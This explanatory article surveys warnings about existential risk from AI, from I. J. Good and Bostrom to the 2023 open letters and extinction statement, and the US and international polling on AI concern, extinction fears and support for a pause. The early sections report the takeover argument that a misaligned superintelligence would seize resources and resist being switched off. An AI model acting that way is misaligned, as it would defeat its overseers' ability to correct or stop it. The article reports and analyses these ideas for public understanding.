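# Public and academic concern about AI threats, and the pessimism of AI forecasts

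## The warnings and the people who gave them

Artificial intelligence (AI), the effort to build machines that can do what people need intelligence for, has been a field of research since 1956. Its critics have long argued over what it will do to work, privacy and war. A small group of philosophers, scientists and programmers had a more extreme worry, that a sufficiently capable machine could escape human control and that humanity might not survive. For decades, most people came across this idea in films or in interviews with famous people. In the spring of 2023, hundreds of people in the field, including the heads of leading AI companies, publicly endorsed the concern.

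### The claim about control

The idea goes back to the 1960s. Irving John Good, a mathematician who had broken codes at Bletchley Park, reasoned that a machine cleverer than any person would also be better at designing machines. It could design a better successor, which could do the same, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human ability far behind. Good was hopeful about this. According to a 2012 University of Cambridge account, he thought the "survival of man" depended on building such a machine.

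In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) described how a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, could cause a disaster without malice. In his example, people tell it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. This happens because its makers stated the goal badly and it is too powerful for anyone to stop. Later writers gave a reason to expect trouble from many goals, not just a few unlucky ones: extra resources help with almost any task, and a machine can't finish its task if someone switches it off.

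The argument depends on people being able to build such a system, failing to give it the goals they meant, and then losing the chance to correct it. Someone can accept the first of these conditions and doubt the other two.

Most of what people fear from AI could happen even if its owners were able to stop it. In misuse, the AI works as instructed, and the danger comes from the person using it. In 2022, for instance, researchers showed that a model for finding medicines could be used to propose new biochemical weapons. Job loss needs no malfunction either, since it follows when AI does the work its owners bought it for. Bias can appear in quite simple systems, such as a program that ranks job applicants and marks down one group of them. Most of these harms are already happening or could happen soon. People who tell pollsters that they worry about AI may have any of them in mind.

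Bostrom's paper also introduced the term existential risk. He sorted risks by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover, and reserved the term for risks that are both global and terminal, where the outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The term covers a future in which people survive but permanently lose their prospects, but not a world war fought with conventional weapons, because humanity could rebuild. Bostrom listed the ways of sudden extinction in rough order of likelihood, though he claimed little for the order. Misuse of nanotechnology came first and badly programmed superintelligence fourth.

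### From a Cambridge centre to an open letter

In 2012 the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a software engineer who had co-founded Skype, proposed a Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. It would cover biotechnology, nanotechnology and extreme climate change as well as AI. Tallinn had told Price that in his pessimistic moments he thought an AI accident more likely to kill him than cancer or heart disease. Price compared the danger to that facing gorillas, which are dying out because humans, without being hostile to them, run the environment to suit themselves. Price and Tallinn argued that scholars were neglecting the question because it sounded like science fiction, though neither claimed to know that a disaster was coming. Some tabloids called the place the centre for Terminator studies, according to *Artificial intelligence and existential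 risk*, Brigitte Nerlich's (2023) survey of the British press.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* followed in 2014 and made the argument at full length. That May the physicist Stephen Hawking, with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, wrote in *The Independent* that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction might be "our worst mistake in history". In October Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat" and that its makers were "summoning the demon". He also leaned towards "some regulatory oversight", according to the fuller quotation in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI*. Kedmey (2014) quoted the demon remark in the headline of *Elon Musk warns artificial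 intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*.

Hawking's best-known remark came that December, in answer to a question about the software he used to speak. In the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, he predicted that a full AI would redesign itself ever faster, and that humans could not compete because biological evolution is slow. Rollo Carpenter, who built the chatbot Cleverbot, disagreed in the same article and expected people to stay in charge for a decently long time. Hawking's and Musk's warnings made the idea famous, but neither man was an AI researcher, and their warnings did not show what the field thought of it.

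AI researchers joined in with an open letter in January 2015, which was much milder than the signatures of Hawking and Musk might suggest. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tegmark, Tallinn and others had founded the year before to reduce extreme risks from technology, drafted the letter and circulated it at a conference in Puerto Rico. The letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), asked for more research on making AI "robust and beneficial", so that systems "do what we want them to do". It raised the prospect of ending disease and poverty and did not mention extinction, although a longer attached paper discussed loss of control after nearer-term matters such as AI's effect on the economy. Tegmark wanted common ground between people who feared superintelligence and people such as Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, who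 thought the press was maligning his field.

The signers of the 2015 open letter on AI included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, three pioneers of the neural networks behind modern AI, along with the founders of the company DeepMind, Etzioni, Bostrom and the head of the chip maker Nvidia. More than 11,000 people eventually signed. But signing the letter is weak evidence that someone feared for humanity's survival. LeCun, for example, has since put the chance of an AI catastrophe below 0.01%. Later in 2015, Hawking and more than 1,000 scientists signed a separate letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, but that concern is largely about misuse.

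### The spring of 2023

The American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. It had more than 100 million users by January, according to Murray's account for the University of California, and the press kept writing about it. In mid-March the company released GPT-4, a more capable model.

The Future of Life Institute's second open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, is dated 22 March 2023. Its signers called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety rules that outside auditors would check. The signers also asked policymakers for new regulators, tracking of large stocks of computing power,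 watermarks on AI output, liability for harm, and public money for safety research.

The proposed pause would not have stopped most AI work. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), it concerned a handful of companies and left products already on the market alone. The institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting Bengio, Russell and the heads of several nonprofits. Everyone else first saw it when the institute invited them to sign.

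Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signers on 29 March, including Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, whose company Stability AI was building image generators. The total is now 31,810. Somebody shared the letter before its release date and others added false names to the early list, so the institute had to tighten its checks. A larger problem with interpreting the signatures is that people could sign for different reasons. Only two of the letter's four main questions concern machines that might replace humanity or escape its control, while the other two concern propaganda and the automation of jobs. The institute itself conceded that not all signers agreed with the whole letter.

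At the start of May, Hinton left Google and warned of existential risk from AI. His warning carried weight because he had won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, had helped invent the technology, and had worked for one of the companies racing to develop it. Nerlich describes him as a new player in British coverage, though he had signed the 2015 letter.

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published the shortest of the warnings four weeks later, on 30 May. Its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signers did not ask for a pause, law or agency. David Krueger, a researcher then at Cambridge, had suggested a single sentence to draw a broader consensus than a long letter could. The Center also wanted experts to see how many of their colleagues shared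 the concern, because people found it hard to raise.

Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, reported more than 350 signers on the day of release. Hinton and Bengio led the list. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also signed, as did Bill Gates, a former president of Estonia and professors from Chinese universities. The leaders of Meta, where LeCun worked, were conspicuously absent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The organisers confirmed each signer by email or in person, perhaps because of the trouble in March. Company heads were now warning about their own products, and the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023), published the same day, already raised the question of whether this was marketing.

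This statement is much better evidence than the two letters of what people in the field believed, because its only claim is about extinction. It doesn't show how likely the signers thought extinction was, since someone who put the chance at 1% could sign as readily as someone who put it at 90%.

### P(doom) and "doomer"

People in the field use "P(doom)" as shorthand for a person's stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. In probability theory, P(x) means the chance of x. The term comes from the "rationalist" community, a loose network of people interested in reasoning and AI, centered on the web forum LessWrong. The programmer Tim Tyler may have been the first to use it, in a comment there in 2009. It was jargon, and partly a dark joke, until reporters picked it up in 2023.

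The figures are often not comparable, partly because people can mean different things by "doom." The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, discusses four broad ways to define such a catastrophe, the first of which is human extinction. Even one person's estimate can change a great deal with the definition. Paul Christiano, who researches how to make AI systems act as people intend, wrote in 2023 that he saw about a 20% chance of an AI takeover, but about a 50% chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI.

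People also leave out the time frame or condition attached to a figure. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Other people's figures run to 2100 or have no end date. The computer scientist Geoffrey Irving said 50% in October 2026, on the condition that somebody builds superintelligence. Bengio's 2023 figure of about 20% sounds much lower, but he had started from an even chance that AI would reach human level within ten years, and thought it more likely than not that AI, or people using it, would then turn against humanity on a large scale. If both figures assumed the same condition, Irving and Bengio might hardly disagree. Hinton has given a figure of more than 50% on his own reading of the problem, and 10 to 20% once he allows for the views of others.

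Before the debate over AI, "doomer" was used on internet forums in the 2000s for people who expected industrial society to collapse when oil ran short. In AI, it is a mostly dismissive label for someone who thinks a catastrophe is likely. It is as imprecise as P(doom), since a speaker may apply it to someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 10% or at 95%.

### Two research communities

Nearly everyone who drafted these warnings belongs to or is close to the field of AI safety, which studies how to prevent accidents, misuse and loss of control of AI, often with advanced systems in mind. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), one of the field's research agendas, begins its reading list on existential risk with Good's paper. The field of AI ethics studies harms such as bias, surveillance and unfair treatment, mostly from systems already in use. Two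 of its best-known figures, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender, wrote an influential paper with two colleagues in 2021 on the dangers of large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT.

The pause letter cited that paper in its first footnote, in the same list as Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Gebru and others still called the letter sensationalist and objected that it emphasized a science-fiction scenario over problems people have today. The Future of Life Institute replied that it also took discrimination, misinformation and lost work seriously, and that the challenges were not mutually exclusive. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence since the 2000s, objected that six months was far too short and that the pause should have no end date. The fields do overlap somewhat. Marian Croak, who ran Google's centre for responsible AI, signed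 the extinction statement.

Signatures on a letter are a poor guide to how far a fear has spread, because the organisers choose whom to ask. Polls are better, since they can track how many members of the public report worry as long as the wording stays the same, though people may answer with little thought. Counts of news stories and academic papers measure attention, which can grow among people who think the danger is nonsense. Surveys of AI researchers record what specialists expect, but those who reply may differ from those who don't. Only scored forecasts test the pessimists' predictions against events, and because nobody can usefully score a forecast of extinction, they test the nearer predictions that came with it. To find out whether warnings change minds, researchers run survey experiments that show randomly chosen groups different texts and compare the answers. These isolate the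 effect of a warning, but often measure it only a few minutes after reading. Political episodes show what governments did after a warning, but it is usually harder to establish that they did it because of the warning.

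## What opinion polls have measured since 2021

The clearest record of how Americans feel about AI comes from the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation. Since 2021 Pew has asked six times whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. It surveys a probability sample, which means that it recruits people at random, mostly by writing to a sample of addresses, so almost any adult could be chosen. Opt-in panels are cheaper and consist of people who signed up to answer surveys, often for pay.

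The national percentages below come from Pew Research Center (2026), and the figures by age come from its *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

| Dates of survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | More concerned, aged 18–29 | More concerned, aged 50–64 | More concerned, aged 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 Nov 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 | 31 | 41 | 43 |
| 12–18 Dec 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 | 29 | 43 | 45 |
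| 31 Jul–6 Aug 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 | 42 | 59 | 61 |
| 12–18 Aug 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 | 39 | 56 | 59 |
| 9–15 Jun 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 | 47 | 52 | 56 |
| 22–28 Jun 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 | 55 | 47 | 59 |

Concern rose by 15 points over the period, and 14 of those points came between December 2022 and August 2023. The national figure has barely moved since. On net, about two thirds of the jump came from people who had chosen the middle answer and the rest from people who had been mainly excited.

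Those eight months included the spread of ChatGPT, the release of GPT-4, the pause letter, Hinton's departure from Google and the extinction statement. Because all of these fell between the same two surveys, nobody can tell from Pew's figures which of them changed people's answers. The warnings may have caused the rise, but so may ChatGPT itself. A change in the question's wording probably didn't. In 2021 Pew opened with a short definition and asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs", which it later shortened to "artificial intelligence (AI)". Answers hardly changed after the rewording, then jumped a year later with no further change to the question.

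Bentley University and the polling company Gallup, which also uses a random panel, ask whether AI does more harm than good. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 40% of Americans thought so in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. In Pew's surveys, concern fell by only two points between 2023 and 2025, about as much as chance could produce.

Answers to other repeated questions also suggest that opinion soured from about the start of 2025. The polling company YouGov (2025) reported that the share of Americans who expected AI to affect society negatively rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 55% of adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% in April 2025.

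These results are consistent with Pew's flat trend. Pew asks whether people feel more concerned or more excited, so someone who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and is now badly worried gives the same answer both times. The other surveys cover what people expect AI to do, which can change without shifting the balance of their feelings. Pew's results are therefore good evidence that worry spread in 2023, but weak evidence that it stopped growing afterwards.

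### The effect of a middle answer

Max Roser, the founder of Our World in Data, compared five recent American surveys, all with probability samples, in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026). In every survey, more people were negative about AI than positive. But the share who were positive depended heavily on whether the pollster let people avoid choosing. Pew and Gallup both offer a middle answer, and only 9% were positive in each survey. Quinnipiac offers only "more good" or "more harm", and 34% chose "more good".

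People can legitimately cite the 9% to argue that the public has turned against AI, or the 34% to argue that opinion is divided. The respondents who account for the difference mostly have mixed feelings, and they probably don't hold a firm view that a better question would reveal.

Polls that ask about each feeling separately get different results. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 80% of adults were very or somewhat concerned about AI, far above Pew's 52%. In the same poll, 35% were very or somewhat excited, so some people were both. YouGov (2026) lets people choose as many feelings as they like. In the spring of 2026, the most common choice was "cautious" at 54%, ahead of "concerned" at 47%.

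People are also more pessimistic about AI's effect on the country than on themselves. In March, 70% told the Quinnipiac University Poll that AI would reduce job opportunities, but only 30% of those with jobs worried that it would make their own obsolete. Both had risen since April 2025, from 56% and 21%. In an October 2026 poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, 57% of Americans called AI bad for society, while 50% called it good for them personally and 49% called it bad.

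The trend is clearest in worry about jobs. In Pew's surveys, the share of adults who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. In Gallup's surveys, which ask about the next ten years, the share rose from 73% to 79% in one year.

### Young adults

Pew's national figure has been steady, but between 2023 and 2026 the share who were mainly concerned rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 among those aged 50 to 64. Samples of a single age group are small, so one odd result means little, but both of these changes built up over several surveys.

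Gallup's data also show young adults becoming more negative about AI. The share of adults under 30 who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. Two random panels with different questions therefore show the same trend. In the same age group, the share who trusted companies to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20% in a year, and the share who expected job losses rose from 62% to 75%.

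In Pew's latest survey, young adults were about as concerned about AI as people over 65. They used to be the age group that liked it most, with a quarter of them mainly excited in 2021. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 35% of Generation Z (born from 1997 to 2008) and 39% of baby boomers were very concerned about AI. Generation Z stood out on work, with 81% expecting fewer job opportunities, compared with 66% of baby boomers.

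### Party differences

In June 2026, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI, according to Pew figures that Roser cites. Pew's headline for its report on these figures was that Democrats are "now" the more worried party. However, the size of the gap between the parties depends on how strong a worry must be for the pollster to count it.

In these polls, the gap between Democrats and Republicans is wider when only the strongest concern is counted. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 89% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans were at least somewhat concerned, but the gap nearly doubles among the very concerned, at 49% and 28%. A University of Wisconsin–Madison survey (2026) found that 85% of Democrats and 84% of Republicans thought AI at least somewhat risky for society. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026)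 reported that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks "very serious".

Democrats and Republicans both worry about AI, but Democrats are now clearly more worried on most questions. The political scientist Matt Levendusky reasonably calls the concern bipartisan in a release from the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, because he was comparing AI with immigration, inflation and the economy, on which the parties are much further apart.

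Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives* reported in March 2026 that 52% of voters, and 58% of Republicans, were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans. Some conservatives who otherwise think well of AI evidently share this concern. Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* reported that in a later Fox poll 53% of Republicans had a favourable view of AI and 61% of Democrats had an unfavourable one.

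### Fear of extinction

Pew's 52% includes people who worry only about jobs or fake videos. Pollsters have to ask about extinction directly to learn how many people fear it.

Since April 2023, the month after the pause letter, YouGov has asked how concerned people are about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". YouGov reported that 46% were very or somewhat concerned that April, and the figure was 43% in November (YouGov, 2023). It was lowest in late 2024, at 36%, in a survey with the same wording cited in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* It was 37% in March 2025 and back to 43% by June.

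Each of these polls has a margin of error of up to about four points, so the difference between 46% and 43% may be sampling error. The fall to 36% is too large to dismiss that way. The alarm of spring 2023 seems to have partly faded as attention to the letters declined, and something seems to have revived it in the first half of 2025, more than a year before the next big wave of warnings.

Liberals and conservatives have also diverged in their concern about AI ending humanity. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned. By September 2026, the figure had risen to 61% among liberals, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. It was almost unchanged among conservatives, at 44%, although President Trump called the warnings a hoax.

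#### What the 46% meant

YouGov's first poll, of 20,810 adults in April 2023, drew criticism because respondents had read about the pause letter and its "profound risks to society and humanity" just before the extinction question. YouGov therefore ran a second poll of 1,000 people. It moved the pause question to the end, asked about AI alongside eight other threats, and let people say that extinction by AI was impossible, which 10% did. The result was again 46%, so priming doesn't explain the number.

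But the figure looks less impressive beside those for other threats. Two thirds of people were at least somewhat concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity, and as many were about world war. Pandemics followed at 53% and climate change at 52%, which put AI fifth of the nine threats. An alien invasion came last, at 25%. One person in ten was concerned about all nine.

Ticking "somewhat concerned" takes little effort, and a quarter of the sample did so for aliens, a danger that hardly anybody spends time on. Some of the 46% who expressed concern about AI must have answered just as casually. Subtracting one figure from the other would not correct for this, because AI exists and some people have good reasons to fear it, but the "somewhat" answers are weaker evidence of concern than those of the 18% who were very concerned.

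Fear of extinction was also more common among younger adults, while general unease about AI was more common among older ones. In April 2023, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned that AI would end humanity, twice the share among people over 65. In Pew's survey that summer, 61% of older adults were worried about AI in daily life, compared with 42% of younger adults. YouGov attributed part of the difference to broader pessimism among the young. Thirty percent of under-30s thought humanity was at least somewhat likely to end within ten years from any cause, compared with 13% of the oldest group.

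Among people who often used AI tools, 63% were afraid of extinction, compared with 37% of people who never used them. In YouGov's poll of June 2025, 51% of weekly users expected AI to be good for society and 27% expected it to be bad, so dislike of the tools doesn't explain the difference. Heavy users are younger on average, which may explain some of it. Still, the difference counts against the idea that the fear comes mainly from unfamiliarity and will fade as people get used to chatbots.

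#### How far to trust an opt-in panel

YouGov recruits from an opt-in panel, picks respondents who match the population, and weights the answers by traits such as age, sex, race, education and past vote. Weighting corrects for traits the company knows about, but not for whatever makes some people join a paid panel or click through it without reading. Roser left opt-in polls out of his comparison. He cites a case in which 20% of Americans under 30 in an opt-in poll agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, compared with 3% when Pew put the question to its random panel.

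That example concerns young adults and an outlandish statement, so it is directly relevant to the 60% of under-30s who feared extinction by AI. I would not rely much on that number. The trend over time is more reliable, since careless answers should inflate each poll by roughly the same amount.

### Three polls from one autumn

In September 2026, staff at AI companies gave new warnings of extinction, and several company heads called for a slowdown. Within about five weeks, pollsters had produced three polls on the issue, with headline figures of 73%, 63% and 33%.

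The highest figure is from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September. Its interviewers asked how concerned people were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival".

The middle one is from a poll for the news outlet Politico. Public First, a London research firm, asked 2,064 adults online between 13 and 15 September how large the risk was that AI would destroy humanity. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) gives the detailed answers. Politico's summary, quoted in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, was that 63% of Americans "say AI could destroy humanity one day".

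The lowest figure comes from Ipsos, which surveyed 2,545 adults for ABC News and the Washington Post between 9 and 13 October. Respondents rated several possible consequences of the growth of AI, and 33% saw a "high risk" of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's syndicated copy of ABC's report, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

| Poll | Answers (%) | Headline figure | Strongest answers only |
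|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | Very concerned 38, somewhat 35, not so 14, not at all 11 | 73 | 38 |
| Politico/Public First | Almost certain 17, significant risk 20, moderate risk 26 | 63 | 37 |
| ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos | High risk 33 | 33 | 33 |

The polls disagree mostly because their headline figures include different answers. Quinnipiac's 73% includes everyone who was "somewhat concerned", and Politico's 63% includes everyone who saw a "moderate risk", while the ABC poll's 33% includes only people who saw a high risk. Without the milder answers, Quinnipiac's figure falls to 38% and Politico's to 37%. These categories aren't equivalent, and the close match with ABC's figure is partly luck. But this breakdown summarizes American opinion that autumn far better than any of the headlines. About a third of adults took the danger very seriously, and roughly another third gave it some weight.

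Wording explains some of the remaining difference. Quinnipiac's question is very easy to agree with, because people can believe a system "could potentially threaten" survival while thinking the threat is unlikely to arise or to end in extinction. The ABC poll is stricter because it asks about extinction itself and counts only people who call the risk high. It also listed extinction with more ordinary dangers. Of the five that ABC reported, hacking came first, with 73% calling it a high risk, followed by job losses at 65%, people losing the ability to make their own decisions at 62%, inequality at 54%, and then extinction. People who had just called hacking a high risk may well have wanted to give extinction a lower rating.

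Sampling explains little of the gap between these polls. Quinnipiac dials random telephone numbers and Ipsos draws on a random panel, so the two polls that are 40 points apart both use probability samples. The poll with the middle result was conducted online, and polls of that kind usually rely on opt-in panels. A good sample helps a pollster reach the right people, but it doesn't remove the effect of question wording. The medium may have had a small effect, since Quinnipiac's respondents spoke to a live interviewer and Ipsos's answered on a screen.

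None of the three polls can show how much the September warnings frightened people, because none has earlier answers to the same question for comparison. Answers to the questions that pollsters did repeat barely changed. In Quinnipiac's poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in daily life, down from 55% in March. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 39% thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. With 1,277 respondents, that three-point rise could be chance. It was small even though 69% had followed the news about companies calling for a slowdown.

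In Politico's poll, the same share of Harris and Trump voters, 17%, thought it almost certain that AI would destroy humanity. More Harris voters (26%) than Trump voters (17%) chose the next category down, a significant risk. In the ABC poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction.

### Concern, probability and priority

People who say they are "concerned" about extinction by AI may mean that they expect it, or that it would be terrible even if it is unlikely. Someone who puts the chance at 1% can sensibly be very concerned, as many people are about a rare disease. Polls about concern therefore can't be turned into an average P(doom), though people often read them that way.

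YouGov's 2023 poll asked people how likely various threats were to wipe out humanity and how concerned they were about each. For some threats, the answers differed widely. For example, 62% of people thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42% were concerned about it, presumably because some believers don't regard it as bad. For AI the two figures were close, with 44% calling it likely and 46% concerned. But only 18% thought the human race was likely to end within ten years from any cause, so if people answered consistently, most of the 44% were thinking of a more distant future.

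A more recent estimate is lower. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument, from the end of May to early June 2026, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

In the same poll, only 6% of voters named AI among their two most important political issues. Of all voters, 25% thought AI would probably kill everyone but left it off their list, and they made up more than nine in ten of those who expected extinction.

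Respondents may not mean what they say about extinction, since people who thought a machine would probably kill their children would hardly rank that below the price of groceries. They may also think of an "issue" as something that politicians argue about and could fix, and before September 2026 the parties had hardly fought over extinction. Or they may expect it long after their deaths, or see nothing that a vote could do about it. A poll can't separate these explanations, which have very different consequences for politics. People who merely see no remedy might act as soon as a candidate offered one, but those who don't believe their own answers will not.

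AI also ranks below several other dangers when people must choose between them. In August 2025, YouGov asked people to pick up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction. Nuclear war led with 55%, followed by climate change with 34%, a pandemic with 26%, an asteroid with 22% and AI with 16% (YouGov, 2025). That is much less than the 43% who had been concerned about it two months before, but people who are quite worried about AI could still leave it out when they can pick only three causes from a long list.

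This limit also distorts the comparison between parties. In the August poll, 56% of Democrats used one of their choices on climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans, which left Republicans more room to pick other threats. So although 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats picked AI, this doesn't show that Republicans feared it more.

In two September polls, Americans worried more about people using AI to cause harm than about AI causing harm on its own. In Quinnipiac's poll, 52% said they worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% said they worried more about autonomous AI agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported the same order from a YouGov survey. Most Americans worried that AI models would harm people on their own, and even more worried that people would use them to harm others. Many of the 73% who feared for human survival in Quinnipiac's poll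 may therefore have had in mind a terrorist or an army using AI, rather than Bostrom's runaway machine.

### Slowing down

Questions about the pace of AI development come closest to measuring what people want done. Most Americans would like it to slow down. In an October 2026 AP-NORC poll, 64% said that AI was developing too fast (Scripps News, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). Support for stopping development varies much more, and again depends partly on which answers people can choose from.

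When Quinnipiac offered four options in September, 30% of respondents wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. When other pollsters asked people to choose between pausing and continuing, about half chose a pause. In Politico's poll, 48% wanted to pause and 31% wanted to continue. UA.News' *63% of US voters oppose AI data centers near homes* describes an October poll for the broadcaster CNBC in which 52% of registered voters wanted a pause until Congress adopted safety rules, and 32% wanted to continue to avoid falling behind China.

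When a poll doesn't include slowing down as an option, many people who would have chosen it choose a pause instead. A campaigner who then reports that half the country wants a pause is citing a real result, but a good part of that half would accept a slowdown.

The arguments included in a poll question also seem to affect the answers, mainly the share of people who oppose a pause. Politico's pollsters gave the argument for a pause, that AI was already good enough and stopping would reduce the risks. Cumhuriyet's *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor* records that they also gave the argument for continuing, that advanced AI could bring large benefits. CNBC's question mentioned China. Almost a third of people opposed a pause in both polls. In September's Reuters/Ipsos poll, which asked whether slowing down would be good or bad, only 13% said bad and 55%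 said good.

That comparison mixes pauses with slowdowns, so it isn't a clean test. YouGov ran one in April 2023, when it gave three random groups different versions of a question about a six-month pause:

- The bare question, with no arguments, had 57% in favour and 22% against.
- A version that quoted the letter's fears had 61% in favour and 19% against.
- A version that added the critics' case had 60% in favour and 20% against.

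YouGov concluded that wording had little effect, but with about 330 people in each group, the test could have missed a difference of several points. The biggest gap was between the two polls. In this one, 61% supported a pause, compared with 69% of a much larger sample asked the same question about a week earlier. The earlier respondents were asked right after the letter came out, and before seeing any list of other possible causes of the end of the world.

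The Future of Life Institute (2025), the organisation behind that letter, later commissioned its own polling. Just under two thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until its safety was proven, and nearly three quarters wanted development to be slow and heavily regulated. The first figure is higher than those from the news organisations in 2026. A campaign group's poll on its own demand calls for a little caution, but the wording is probably enough to explain the difference, because "until safety is proven" makes a pause sound like ordinary product testing.

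People who want to slow AI down also don't want to lose to China. In the CBS poll, very few people wanted to stop AI completely, and most thought the United States needed to develop it faster than China does. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% said it mattered more to develop AI safely than to stay ahead of the rest of the world, and 23% said the opposite. Reuters/Ipsos made people choose between the two goals, which CBS did not. Most people would choose safety if they had to, but they would prefer to have both. Trump's core supporters are an exception. In the CNBC poll, nearly 55% of them wanted companies to continue and 27% wanted a pause.

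Politico also asked what people thought of the executives who give the warnings. About half of respondents thought the executives sincerely believed AI might destroy humanity, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing meant to make their products look powerful. But in Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86% wanted to require these companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed them down.

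### Other countries

Americans are among the people most worried about AI. In the spring of 2025, Pew asked adults in 25 countries whether they were more concerned or more excited about it. Across those countries, a median of 34% were more concerned, 42% were equally concerned and excited, and 16% were more excited. Concern was highest in the United States and Italy, where 50% were more concerned than excited, just ahead of Australia, Brazil and Greece. It was lowest in South Korea, at 16%.

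No more than about three in ten people were mainly excited in any of the 25 countries, even where concern was low, and in South Korea most people chose the middle answer. Both rich and poor countries appear at each end of the list, so wealth alone can't explain the differences in concern.

In parts of Asia, most people are optimistic when asked about AI's usefulness. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, which Stanford University's AI Index published in 2025, 83% of people in China said that products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, as did 80% in Indonesia and 77% in Thailand. In Canada, the United States and the Netherlands, 40% or less said so.

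Some of this difference is due to who answers. Ipsos surveys people online, and it warns that its samples in China, Indonesia and Thailand are more urban, educated and affluent than the population. Such people have more to gain from AI and may be more optimistic about technology. This probably inflates the figures for those countries, but it can't explain the whole 40-point gap.

Neither survey included a question about extinction, so it is unsafe to infer that people in China or Indonesia are unworried about it. In the United States, weekly users of AI tend to think well of it, but the Americans who used it most in 2023 were also the most afraid that it would end humanity.

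YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reports that worry about AI's impact was growing in Britain in September 2026, during the same round of warnings that prompted the American polls.

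## How news coverage of AI danger changed

The amount of news about AI multiplied in 2023, as polls showed a jump in concern. The tone of the coverage also grew more worried, but it changed much less than the volume, and extinction remained a fairly small part of the coverage. Most of the evidence comes from content analysis, in which researchers sort and count what articles contain, usually by computer because there are too many to read.

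### Before ChatGPT

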